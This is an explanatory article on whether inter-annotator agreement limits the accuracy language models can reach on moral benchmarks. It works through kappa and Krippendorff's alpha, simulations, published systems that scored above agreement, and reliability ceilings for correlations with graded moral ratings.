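# Inter-annotator agreement as a limit on accuracy in moral benchmarks

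## What the ceiling claim says and how agreement is measured

A moral benchmark is a set of short scenarios or statements that researchers use to test a language model's moral judgment. Several annotators, who may be crowdworkers, trained coders or members of an online forum, label each one, for example as "wrong" or "not wrong". The model's accuracy is the share of items on which it gives the same label as the annotators. This is simple to measure when the annotators agree, but they often disagree on moral questions.

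Suppose five annotators read an invented item, "I told my sister I was ill so that I would not have to look after her children." Four label it "wrong" and one labels it "not wrong". If the benchmark keeps only the majority label, a model that answers "wrong" scores 100%. If the benchmark keeps the label of one annotator picked at random, the same answer has an expected score of 80%. The annotators agree with one another 60% of the time, because six of the ten possible pairs agree and the other four include the dissenter. The ceiling claim, a common view in machine learning, is that this pairwise agreement rate limits accuracy, so no model can meaningfully score above 60% when people agree with each other only 60% of the time.

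### The claim and its spread

In its strict form, the claim is that a model cannot agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, put it as an inequality for two annotators and one model:

agreement(A₁, A₂) ≥ ½ × [agreement(M, A₁) + agreement(M, A₂)]

Here A₁ and A₂ stand for the two annotators' labels and M for the model's, and both sides use the same measure of agreement. The loose form of the claim is only that low agreement among annotators predicts low scores for models, so a model that scored higher than the annotators would not refute it. Richie and colleagues suspect that authors use the words "bound", "ceiling" and "limit" for both forms, though they read most of the literature as meaning the strict one.

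The difference affects how people use a dataset. On the strict form, a dataset is no longer useful once a model reaches the annotators' agreement, and it should be replaced. Richie and colleagues give the example of Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, who judged in 2015 that models had reached the agreement ceiling on older sets of word pairs that people had rated for relatedness, and so collected new ratings to build another benchmark, SimLex-999. If agreement is not a ceiling, the older sets could have stayed in use. A developer who believes in the ceiling may also overrate a model, since 58% looks nearly perfect to someone who thinks 60% is the most a model can get.

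In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen tried to find where the claim came from. They looked for natural language processing papers that explicitly state that agreement is an upper bound, and for any sources those papers cite for it. A researcher in the field ran one search and a professional literature service ran another. The searches found six such statements, published between 1992 and 2010, some by prominent people. None of the six cited a source, and neither search found an authoritative source elsewhere.

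The six statements do not all make the same claim. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim wrote in 2007 that average agreement "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier", which is the strict form. Resnik and Lin made a weaker claim in 2010, that agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance", and Gale, Church and Yarowsky had written something close to this in 1992. If labels are unreliable, a benchmark may fail to tell a good model from a better one, even if both score above the annotators' agreement. Boguslav and Cohen treat all six statements as versions of one assumption, which is a fair description of how people use them, but the claim about measurement may well hold even if evidence refutes the claim about accuracy.

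Five years later, Richie and colleagues listed fifteen papers from 2017 to 2021 that still repeat the claim, including an earlier one by Richie himself. Some appeared in outlets such as *JAMA Network Open* and *Nature Human Behaviour*. They also found the claim in lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh, the University of Edinburgh and the City University of New York, in slides by the textbook authors Jurafsky and Martin, and in a widely read researcher's blog post on benchmarks. By their count, Boguslav and Cohen's paper had seven citations by March 2022. Among several reasons, Richie and colleagues suggest that people were eager to believe the claim because it makes their models look better.

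Both surveys looked for people who assert the claim, so they show that it is common and that well-placed people teach it, but not what share of the field accepts it. None of the six early statements concerns moral labels, and several come from work on the meanings of words. Both papers also give evidence against the strict form of the claim. Boguslav and Cohen cite 20 published systems that scored above agreement, and Richie and colleagues use simulations. How far that evidence applies to moral benchmarks depends partly on what the agreement figures measure.

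### Counting agreement

An *item* is one scenario, statement or text that annotators and models judge. The *reference label* is the label against which the benchmark scores a model. It may be one annotator's label or the *majority label*, which is the label that most annotators of the item chose. The *rate of dissent* on an item is the share of its labels that differ from the majority label. For the lie about being ill, it is one in five, or 0.2.

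*Pairwise agreement* compares annotators two at a time. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, give the formula for one item i that c annotators have labelled:

agrᵢ = Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / [c(c − 1)]

The term nᵢₖ is the number of annotators who gave item i the label k, and the sum runs over the possible labels. For the four-to-one split this gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 12/20 = 0.6. The pairwise agreement of a whole dataset is the mean of these values over its items. Pairwise disagreement in the example is 0.4, twice the rate of dissent, because the one dissenter disagrees with each of the other four annotators, which makes four of the ten pairs. Only one annotator in five dissented, but a reader who sees "60% agreement" may think two did. A three-to-two split gives 0.4, which is lower than the 0.5 that two people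 tossing coins would average.

Most papers report something more elaborate than raw percentage agreement because annotators can agree by chance. Two annotators who label at random agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three, so raw percentages from different labelling schemes are not comparable. Uneven use of the labels also changes how often annotators agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio use an example from Di Eugenio and Glass in which 95% of items fall under one label and 5% under the other. Two annotators who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

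*Kappa* is the name of a family of statistics that correct for this. All of them have the form

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement to expect by chance. The denominator is the room that chance leaves for improvement and the numerator is how much of it the annotators filled. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

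The members of the family differ in how they estimate chance agreement. *Cohen's kappa*, for two annotators, uses each annotator's own label frequencies. For every label, it multiplies the share of items the first annotator gave that label by the second annotator's share, then adds up the products. *Fleiss' kappa*, for any number of annotators, pools all the labels, squares each label's overall share and adds up the squares. Its observed agreement is the pairwise agreement just defined. The shared name has caused confusion. Artstein and Poesio point out that Fleiss' statistic actually extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and that computational linguists have usually meant Fleiss' version when they write "kappa".

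Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa differ when one annotator is stricter than the other. Suppose two people label 100 items and agree on 70, calling 35 "wrong" and 35 "not wrong". If each person alone calls 15 of the other 30 items "wrong", both statistics are 0.40. If the same person calls all 30 "wrong" and the other calls none of them "wrong", Fleiss' kappa is still 0.40, but Cohen's rises to about 0.45. Cohen's kappa accounts for the two people's different habits, which make chance agreement less likely, so the same 70 agreements exceed chance by more.

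Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider it a serious defect that Cohen's kappa can rise when annotators differ systematically, because such a difference is evidence that the data are unreliable. Artstein and Poesio are less critical. They say that Cohen's version concerns chance agreement between the two people who produced the labels, that Fleiss' concerns chance agreement between arbitrary annotators, and that the choice should depend on which is of interest. For a moral benchmark, Fleiss' pooled version seems the better fit because the labels are supposed to represent more people than the annotators who supplied them.

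### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed *alpha* for content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, speeches and the like. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels were unrelated to the items, and Dₒ is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item. For simple categories, Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all labels in the dataset differ. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. With simple categories and no missing labels, alpha is almost equal to Fleiss' kappa, differing only by a small sample-size correction that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

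For two annotators and two labels the formula reduces to one line, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives as

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o₀₁ / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the total number of labels (twice the number of items), n₀ and n₁ are the number of labels of each kind, and o₀₁ is the number of items on which the two annotators differ. In his example, Meg and Owen judge ten items and differ on four. Together they use one label 14 times and the other 6 times, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6), or about 0.095. Although they agree on 60% of the items, an alpha this low means their agreement is barely above chance.

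Alpha is popular partly because it can be calculated when labels are missing, which is common in crowdsourced data, where few workers label every item. Alpha compares labels only within an item. It divides each item's count of pairs by the number of its labels minus one, so that each label counts once, no matter how many others it is compared with. An item with ten labels therefore counts twice as much as one with five. An item with a single label is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. In Krippendorff's example, four annotators label twelve items. Of the 48 possible labels, seven are missing and one is the only label on its item, which leaves 40 to work with.

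Alpha can also weight disagreements by how far apart two labels are. Moral datasets often use a scale, say from 1 for "not wrong at all" to 5 for "extremely wrong", on which a disagreement between 4 and 5 is smaller than one between 1 and 5. The weight is the squared distance between the labels. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For an interval scale, on which the steps are equal, it is the difference between the two numbers, so a gap of one step has a weight of 1 and a gap of four steps has a weight of 16. For an ordinal scale, on which only the order is meaningful, the distance between two ranks depends on how many labels in the dataset fall on and between them. The same weights apply to the observed and the expected disagreement.

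The choice of distance can change alpha greatly. Krippendorff's twelve items give an alpha of 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are points on an interval scale. In an example by Hayes and Krippendorff, five annotators rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. The gap was wider there, with an alpha of 0.76 for ranks and 0.48 for unordered categories, because most disagreements were between neighbouring points, which the ordinal distance penalises less than larger disagreements. An alpha from a rating scale is therefore hard to compare with one from a yes-or-no question unless the papers state which distance they used.

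The minimum acceptable alpha is a matter of convention, and Hayes and Krippendorff leave it to the demands of the research problem. They call their 0.76 "a modest degree of reliability". They estimated the uncertainty in this figure by drawing 10,000 new samples from the pairs of ratings, and put the probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 at about 95%, and below 0.70 at about 1%. The ratings would pass a required minimum of 0.700 but probably not one of 0.800. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual page for text-analysis software, draws on Krippendorff's 2019 textbook and lists 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 as possible minimums. Hayes and Krippendorff reject the weaker test of whether agreement is better than chance, because they don't think data that only pass that test can be relied on.

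All of these thresholds concern whether new annotators given the same instructions would produce much the same labels, not how well models score. A dataset with an alpha of 0.5 falls below all three values, but we cannot infer from that alone whether a model can match its majority labels 70% or 95% of the time.

### One agreement rate, three alphas

Suppose two annotators label 100 items "wrong" or "not wrong" and agree on 90. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 10/100 = 0.10. The expected disagreement depends on how the 90 agreements are split between the two labels.

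In the first version of the example, both annotators labeled the 90 items they agreed on "wrong". Each of the ten disputed items adds one "wrong" and one "not wrong", which makes 190 "wrong" labels and 10 "not wrong" labels. Two labels drawn from that pool differ with probability 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199), or about 0.095. The annotators disagreed on 10 of the 100 items, a rate of 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. Krippendorff's one-line formula gives the same result, 1 − (199 × 10)/(190 × 10) = −0.047.

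In the second version, 45 of the 90 agreed items are labeled "wrong" and 45 "not wrong". The pool now holds 100 labels of each kind, so two labels drawn at random from it differ with probability 0.503, and alpha is 1 − (199 × 10)/(100 × 100) = 0.801. The table also includes an intermediate case.

| Both "wrong" | Both "not wrong" | Annotators differ | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
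|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.095 | −0.05 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.256 | 0.61 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.503 | 0.80 |

If a model gives exactly the same answers as the second annotator, and the first annotator's labels are the reference labels, the model's accuracy is 90% in every row, while alpha ranges from slightly worse than chance to a value that meets the 0.800 standard. An alpha value therefore cannot be read as an accuracy, let alone as the highest accuracy a model could reach.

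The value in the first row is rightly low. Someone who answered "wrong" every time without reading the items would match 95% of the labels in that dataset, so 90% agreement is no evidence that the annotators can tell wrong acts from harmless ones. Artstein and Poesio discuss this effect as the prevalence problem, in which high values of alpha and kappa are very hard to get when most items fall under one label. The effect also means that the choice of items influences the figure. Adding 90 plainly harmless acts that both annotators label "not wrong" to the first dataset raises alpha from −0.05 to about 0.90, even though the annotators still disagree on the same ten items.

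The ceiling claim often goes wrong because people compare a chance-corrected agreement figure with a score that isn't corrected for chance. Boguslav and Cohen note that researchers typically compare agreement with a model's F1, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it found. This is justified in tasks such as marking the names in a text, where two people will almost never mark the same stretch by accident, so kappa and F1 coincide. The justification doesn't extend to moral items with two labels, where the chance agreement in Fleiss' formula is never below one half. On a dataset with equal numbers of both labels, an alpha of 0.5 corresponds to pairwise agreement of about 75%. A model with 70% accuracy against one annotator's labels is therefore below the level of agreement between annotators, even though 0.70 is higher than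 the alpha of 0.5.

Alpha also doesn't show why an annotator dissented. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability, whether one annotator labels the same material consistently over time, from replicability, whether independent annotators arrive at the same labels. Measures of replicability, including alpha, combine individual inconsistency and differences between annotators into a single number. Content analysts have traditionally treated low agreement as a fault to fix with better instructions or training. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, call for a revised notion of reliability that allows for valid disagreement. On a moral item, the lone "not wrong" may be noise, a label the annotator would not stand by, caused by something like a slip, a lapse of attention or a passing mood.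 Or it may be value disagreement, a stable difference that arises because this annotator values something the other four do not.

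## What an agreement figure implies about attainable accuracy

A model's score depends only on how often its answers match the reference labels, so the calculation is the same whether a dissenting label is noise or value disagreement. The way people divide over each item determines both how often annotators agree with one another and the highest expected score a model can achieve. Both figures can therefore be calculated from that division to see whether agreement limits the score.

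### One item with two labels

Take a yes/no question, such as whether a certain lie was wrong, and suppose that a share p of some large population would say yes. The benchmark draws its annotators at random from that population. Two of them agree if both say yes, which has probability p², or if both say no, which has probability (1 − p)², so

pairwise agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, the expected pairwise agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A panel of five annotators that divides four to one has a pairwise agreement of 0.60, but some panels of five from the same population will be unanimous, and the average over many panels is 0.68.

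Now suppose the reference label comes from one annotator picked at random. A model matches it with probability p by answering "yes" and 1 − p by answering "no". The best expected score is the larger of the two, here 0.80. A more capable model could not improve on this, because nothing in the item shows which annotator the benchmark picked.

If the reference is a majority label, the model should still give the more common answer, but a small panel sometimes comes down on the other side. The majority of three annotators says yes if all three do or if exactly two do:

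p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

For five annotators the sum has three terms, for five, four and three yes votes:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.942

These are values of the *best attainable score*, the expected score of a predictor that knows every item's label distribution but not the particular labels collected. An item's *label distribution* is the share of the population that would give it each label. The values in the table, which repeats the calculation for other values of p, are calculated, not measured.

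| Share who say yes | Pairwise agreement | Best score against one annotator | Against a majority of three | Against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.942 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Agreement is below the best score in every row except the even split and the unanimous item, where they are equal. This is because p² + (1 − p)² is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, and an average cannot exceed the larger of its inputs. The model can give the more common answer every time, while an annotator picked at random sometimes gives the rarer one. When the model is scored against one annotator, the gap is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which reaches its maximum of 12.5 percentage points when three people in four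 say yes. The gap can be twice that when the model is scored against the majority of five annotators.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports how agreement between models and people changes when the reference is a majority label instead of a single annotator's label. Three people coded each text. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher on average against the label that at least two of the three coders chose than against single coders, even though the models' labels were the same in both comparisons.

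### Two datasets with the same agreement

The items in a real dataset may divide people in different ways. Suppose two invented datasets, A and B, each have as many "yes" labels as "no" labels. In A, every item splits the population 80/20, with half the items leaning towards yes and half towards no. In B, 36% of the items are unanimous and the other 64% split people evenly. The agreement in B is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as in A. Alpha, which corrects for chance, is also the same. Both datasets have an observed disagreement of 0.32 and an expected disagreement of 0.5, so alpha is 0.36.

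| Worked arithmetic | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Best score against one annotator | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Best score against a majority of three | 0.896 | 0.68 |
| Best score against a majority of five | 0.942 | 0.68 |

In dataset B the ceiling claim is true. A perfect predictor gets all the unanimous items and half of the others right, and adding annotators does not help, because the majority on an evenly split item is random however many people vote. In dataset A the claim understates attainable accuracy by 12 points when predictions are scored against one annotator, and by 26 when they are scored against a majority of five. A reader who has only the agreement figure, or only alpha, cannot tell the two datasets apart, and so cannot tell whether a model that scores 68% has reached the limit, as in B, or can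 still improve considerably, as in A.

Dataset B is roughly what we would expect from a benchmark that mixes clear wrongs with real dilemmas. Dataset A could arise if every annotator mislabeled one item in five, or equally if one person in five held a different view on each item and would stand by it. The best attainable scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether a dataset's disagreements come from mistakes or from differing views.

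The two datasets are the extremes for a reference of one annotator. A given amount of disagreement costs a model least when it is spread evenly over the items and most when it all falls on items that split down the middle. If a is the pairwise agreement of a dataset with two labels, the best attainable score against one random annotator therefore lies between

a and ½ × [1 + √(2a − 1)]

For an agreement of a = 0.60, the limit on accuracy is between 0.60 and 0.72. Agreement is therefore the lowest value the limit can take here, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that agreement is a ceiling on accuracy.

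The upper end of the range is of little use when the label is a majority vote. If every item splits people 60/40, pairwise agreement is 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected from coin tosses. Yet the majority vote of 101 annotators would match the population's more common answer about 98% of the time, so a model that always gave that answer could score about 98%.

### How a model can agree more than the annotators do

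Richie and colleagues formulated the strict claim as a comparison between two annotators' agreement with each other and the model's average agreement with each of them. Suppose the annotators agree on 68 of 100 yes/no items. On each of the other 32, the model must match exactly one annotator, which counts as half a match on average. The model therefore gets 16 points from the disputed items, while the annotators' own agreement gets none. To score 68 or lower, the model would have to contradict both annotators on at least 16 of the 68 items on which they agree.

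In dataset A, a perfect predictor contradicts both annotators only when both give the rarer answer, which occurs on 0.2² = 4% of items. It matches both on 64% and one of them on the other 32%, so its average agreement with an annotator is 64 + 16 = 80%. In dataset B it contradicts both on 16% of items, because many of the agreements there arise by chance on evenly split items, and its average is 52 + 16 = 68%. In general, with two labels and raw percentages, a model's average exceeds the annotators' agreement with each other if it contradicts both of them on fewer than half as many items as they differ on.

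Richie and colleagues tested the inequality on two simulated annotators. Each item was a single number x from a standard normal distribution, and each annotator said yes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 50% at x = 0 and 88% at x = 2. Both annotators labelled all 100 test items, and each labelled half of the 1,000 training items. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, to the training labels and compared its predictions with each annotator's test labels. Over 100 simulations, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. Cohen's kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between the annotators.

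The formulas for a single item predict almost exactly these numbers. Averaged over the distribution of x, they give an expected agreement of 0.587, or a kappa of 0.17, and a best attainable score against one annotator of 0.675, or a kappa of 0.35 (worked arithmetic). The simulated model had therefore learned almost everything it could, though a reader who saw only its kappa of 0.35 would probably have called it poor.

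Both annotators in this simulation follow the same rule and differ only by chance. Richie and colleagues point out that the two annotators could also be one person labeling the test items twice, so within-person agreement is not a ceiling on accuracy either.

The second experiment dropped several of these assumptions. One change made one annotator more inclined to say yes than the other by giving them different thresholds. A model trained on both annotators' labels learned a threshold between the two, so it agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. This advantage grew as the thresholds moved further apart. That is consistent with the counting rule above, since different thresholds create more disputed items and the model gets half credit on each.

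Another change made the annotators more consistent. An annotator with a 70% inclination towards yes said yes 70% of the time at the lowest consistency setting, but about 93% and 99% of the time at the two higher ones (calculated from the paper's formula). Agreement then rose to levels that real projects report, with a kappa of 0.6 or 0.7. In another change, the model saw only one of the two numbers that the annotators' answers depended on, much as a language model might lack some background that people use in judging a story. Finally, in half the settings the model answered at random in proportion to its estimated probabilities, instead of always giving the more likely answer.

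There were 54 combinations of these settings, each run 400 times. The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in 46 of them. In seven of the eight exceptions, the model answered at random and lacked the hidden variable. The eighth had a consistent model, the most consistent annotators, equal thresholds and the most important hidden variable. There, the annotators have little noise for a model to average away, and they share knowledge that the model lacks. The model also had the higher average F1 in a middle setting that Richie and colleagues regard as realistic, with an agreement of kappa 0.61, slightly different thresholds and a hidden variable of modest importance.

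The figure of 46 of 54 should not be read as a frequency, because the researchers chose the settings, and they chose the range of the hidden variable so that both outcomes would occur. The experiment does show that the strict claim fails when the model captures most of what the annotators have in common. Whether a language model does this on moral items is an empirical question. The simulated annotators differ only in their threshold on one scale, while people who judge a moral scenario may attend to different features of it, such as the broken promise or the harm. The counting rule still applies to people, because it does not depend on why annotators differ.

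### Published systems above agreement

Boguslav and Cohen looked for real systems that had scored higher than their annotators' agreement, which the strict claim rules out. A literature service found about 100 papers that mention both agreement and a system's F1. They discarded those in which agreement was higher than the score or the two were not explicitly discussed together. This left six papers, with 20 systems that outperformed the annotators' agreement. Four of the papers were biomedical. The tasks included recognising entities in clinical notes, building timelines from medical records, detecting deception in trial recordings and finding stress errors in the German of French speakers.

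For the 20 systems that beat human agreement, median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.836. The other systems had nearly the same median agreement, 0.765, but a median score of only 0.587. Across all systems, median agreement was 0.750 and the median score was 0.638. The claim that agreement is a ceiling on accuracy was therefore wrong as a general rule, but most systems of that period did fall short of human agreement. Richie and colleagues suggest that this is partly why people believed the claim. Most older models fell short because they were missing so much of what annotators use.

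Boguslav and Cohen argued that if the 20 cases were flukes, agreement and score would be unrelated, and they found a rank correlation of 0.81. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because they had kept only the cases in which the score exceeded agreement, and that selection produces a correlation by itself. Two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 correlate at about 0.5 when only pairs with a larger second number are kept.

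Some cases are also better evidence against the claim than others. Most compare F1 with an agreement figure, and when that figure is a kappa for a task with few labels, a higher F1 proves little. In the deception study, kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20 and people detected lies only slightly better than chance, so the study must have had a standard of truth other than the annotators' opinions, which a moral benchmark does not have. The medical timelines are a better parallel because an adjudicator settled the final labels. A few systems beat both the agreement between the annotators and the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator. One sound counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, and the arithmetic above is enough even without one.

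### What agreement still predicts

The looser claim, that low agreement goes with low scores, has better support. Richie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the annotators' agreement and the model's score across their 100 runs. When an annotator happens to give the likelier answer to an item, that label tends to match both the other annotator and the model, so the two figures rise together. But the annotators' rule was the same in every run, so this correlation comes from chance within one simulated task. The rank correlation of 0.51 across all of Boguslav and Cohen's systems is more relevant to differences between tasks. The range derived above also supports the looser claim when the reference is one annotator, since the best attainable score is at most 72% at 60% agreement and at least 90% at 90% agreement.

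If each item has a true label that nobody observes, agreement also limits how accurate the annotators themselves can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a short proof. Two annotators agree at least as often as both are right. If being right is positively correlated between annotators, the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. For a large group of annotators, average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of average agreement. If average agreement is 0.68, for example, average accuracy is at most 0.82. The limit does not apply to a model, which may be more accurate than the average annotator. For contested moral items, the assumption that a true label exists is also in dispute.

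Another defence is that a high enough score does not prove a classifier is better than a person. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) proposes simulating how a person would score on a dataset, given its level of label agreement. It argues that a classifier that outscores a reasonable simulated person may have learned noise in the labels, and on this basis considers a commonly used controversy-detection dataset exhausted. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) takes a similar view. Its human raters agreed at a kappa of only 0.17, and the paper concludes that this figure "caps everything". Yet every model in the study agreed with the expert rater slightly more than the human raters agreed with each other, so the figure evidently did not cap agreement with a person. The paper's explanation, that no judge can be validated against a reference that does not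 exist, is the claim about measurement and is harder to dismiss.

The worry is more serious if the disagreement has a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed that machine learning can tolerate labels of low reliability as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has patterns, a model can learn them along with the real ones, which makes its performance look better than it is. For example, if annotators tend to label any story with swearing in it as "wrong", a model trained on their labels could learn that habit and score well against them, and the score would not show that it had learned anything about wrongness. Random noise cannot raise a score on new items in this way because it contains nothing to learn. The objection is therefore a reason not to take a score above agreement as proof of better judgment, but it does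 not establish agreement as a ceiling on accuracy.

### Graded moral ratings

Many moral datasets ask how wrong an act is on a scale, and researchers then score a model by the correlation between its ratings and the mean human rating. There is a parallel limit here. Write the mean rating of an item by a panel as

Y = T + E

where T is the mean that the whole population would give and E is the error from asking only a few people. The *reliability* R of the panel is the share of the variance of Y that comes from T. It is also the correlation to expect between two separate panels of the same size. A perfect predictor would give T for every item. Because E is unrelated to T, the covariance of T and Y is just the variance of T, so

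correlation(T, Y) = Var(T) / √[Var(T) × Var(Y)] = √[Var(T) / Var(Y)] = √R

Suppose the items' population means have a variance of 0.36, and individual ratings of the same item vary around its mean with a variance of 0.64. Two single raters then correlate at 0.36, and a perfect predictor correlates with one rater at √0.36 = 0.60. Averaging five raters reduces the error variance to 0.64/5 = 0.128. The average has a reliability of 0.36/0.488 = 0.74, so a perfect predictor correlates with it at √0.74 = 0.86. With 20 raters, that correlation rises to 0.96.

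The strict claim also fails for correlation, since the perfect predictor correlates with a panel of five at 0.86, while two such panels correlate with each other at only 0.74. But reliability determines the limit on correlation, whereas agreement did not determine the limit on accuracy. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, datasets A and B both have a single-rater reliability of 0.36, so the correlation with one annotator can be at most 0.60 in both, although their best accuracies are 0.80 and 0.68. The difference arises because a model scored by correlation can give intermediate answers such as 0.8 or 0.5, while a model scored by accuracy has to choose yes or no.

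*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) extends the derivation to datasets in which items have unequal numbers of ratings and some items divide raters more than others. Cumlin suggests using the estimate only with at least 50 items and at least three ratings for each. No public dataset had two independent rounds of ratings, so Cumlin tested the estimate by splitting the raters of four datasets into halves. The square of the estimated limit should equal the correlation between the halves. For a set of speech recordings, the squared estimate was 0.798 and the observed correlation was 0.801. For films, the figures were 0.734 and 0.728. The match was poorer for another speech set, at 0.258 and 0.297. None of the four datasets involves moral judgment, but the derivation does not depend on what people rate.

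The number of raters can affect a model's score more than anything about the model. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), single ratings of how safe streets look in photographs have a reliability of only 0.138. The highest correlation a model can reach with these ratings is 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic representations, found single-rater reliabilities of roughly 0.25 to 0.40, which rose to between 0.72 and 0.84 for the mean of eight raters. The limit is lower if the model is also inconsistent. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates this limit as the square root of the product of the human ratings' reliability and the reliability of the model's predictions.

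*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) uses the correlation between two halves of a panel as the upper bound for any model, which is too low when the model is compared with the full panel's mean. For ratings of how arousing an image is, that correlation was 0.69 in one dataset. The full panel is twice as large, which raises its reliability to about 0.82, so a perfect predictor could correlate with its mean at about 0.90 (worked arithmetic). The models therefore fall further short on arousal than the paper states.

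*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares two correlations that aren't directly comparable. Pairs of human raters correlated at 0.158 on average, while a language model used as a judge correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 raters, which is much easier to match than a single rater. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations, a single rater should correlate with that mean at roughly 0.34 and a perfect predictor at roughly 0.87. The model did better than a typical rater, but by less than the gap between 0.158 and 0.715 suggests, and it was still some way below the 0.87 limit.

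By the square-root rule, if a model correlates with mean moral ratings at r, the reliability of those ratings is at least about r². *Can AI language models replace human participants* (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5 and average human judgments on 464 moral scenarios, which implies a reliability of at least 0.90. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), many models reached 0.97 to 0.99 on another set of moral ratings, which implies at least 0.94. Mean ratings can be this reliable even if individuals disagree a good deal, partly because averaging removes much of the individual variation and partly because the items differ so much. The 464 scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. A set of only close cases would have less variance between items, and therefore a lower limit on the correlation a model could reach.

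A model's ratings can correlate with human ratings at close to the limit set by annotator agreement and still be too high or too low, because adding one point to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two ChatGPT models' ratings correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from those averages on 52 of 60 situations.

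### The limit for a stated reference

The best attainable score is a ceiling only for a stated reference label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026), which covers texts that people label by emotion, distinguishes a reference drawn from one random annotator, a reference set by majority vote, and a comparison with the whole label distribution. For one random annotator, the lowest possible error on an item is 1 minus the largest label share, whatever the number of labels. If 50% of people call an act wrong, 30% call it acceptable and 20% say that it depends, pairwise agreement is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the best attainable score against one random annotator is 0.50.

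If the reference is the label distribution, the model gives a probability for each label and the benchmark scores it by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the labels people choose. The lowest possible penalty is 0.72 bits per item in dataset A and 0.64 bits in dataset B (worked arithmetic). A perfect predictor does better on B by cross-entropy but far better on A by accuracy against a majority, so the choice of reference can change which of two datasets appears harder.

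As Inoshita notes, the limit also depends on the annotators, their instructions, the context they see and the labels they can choose from. Changing any of these may change the label distribution. A predictor given the identity of the annotator who chose the reference label may exceed the limit, because it has more information than the definition allows.

In practice researchers have only a sample of labels, and two or three per item give a poor estimate of the label distribution. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) dealt with this by giving a lower and an upper bound on attainable accuracy. Ten people made each choice between two sentences. The lower bound is the accuracy of predicting each person's choice from the majority of the other nine, and the upper bound includes that person's own vote in the majority. If every choice split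 the population 80/20, the bounds would work out to about 0.79 and 0.80, close to the true limit of 0.80.

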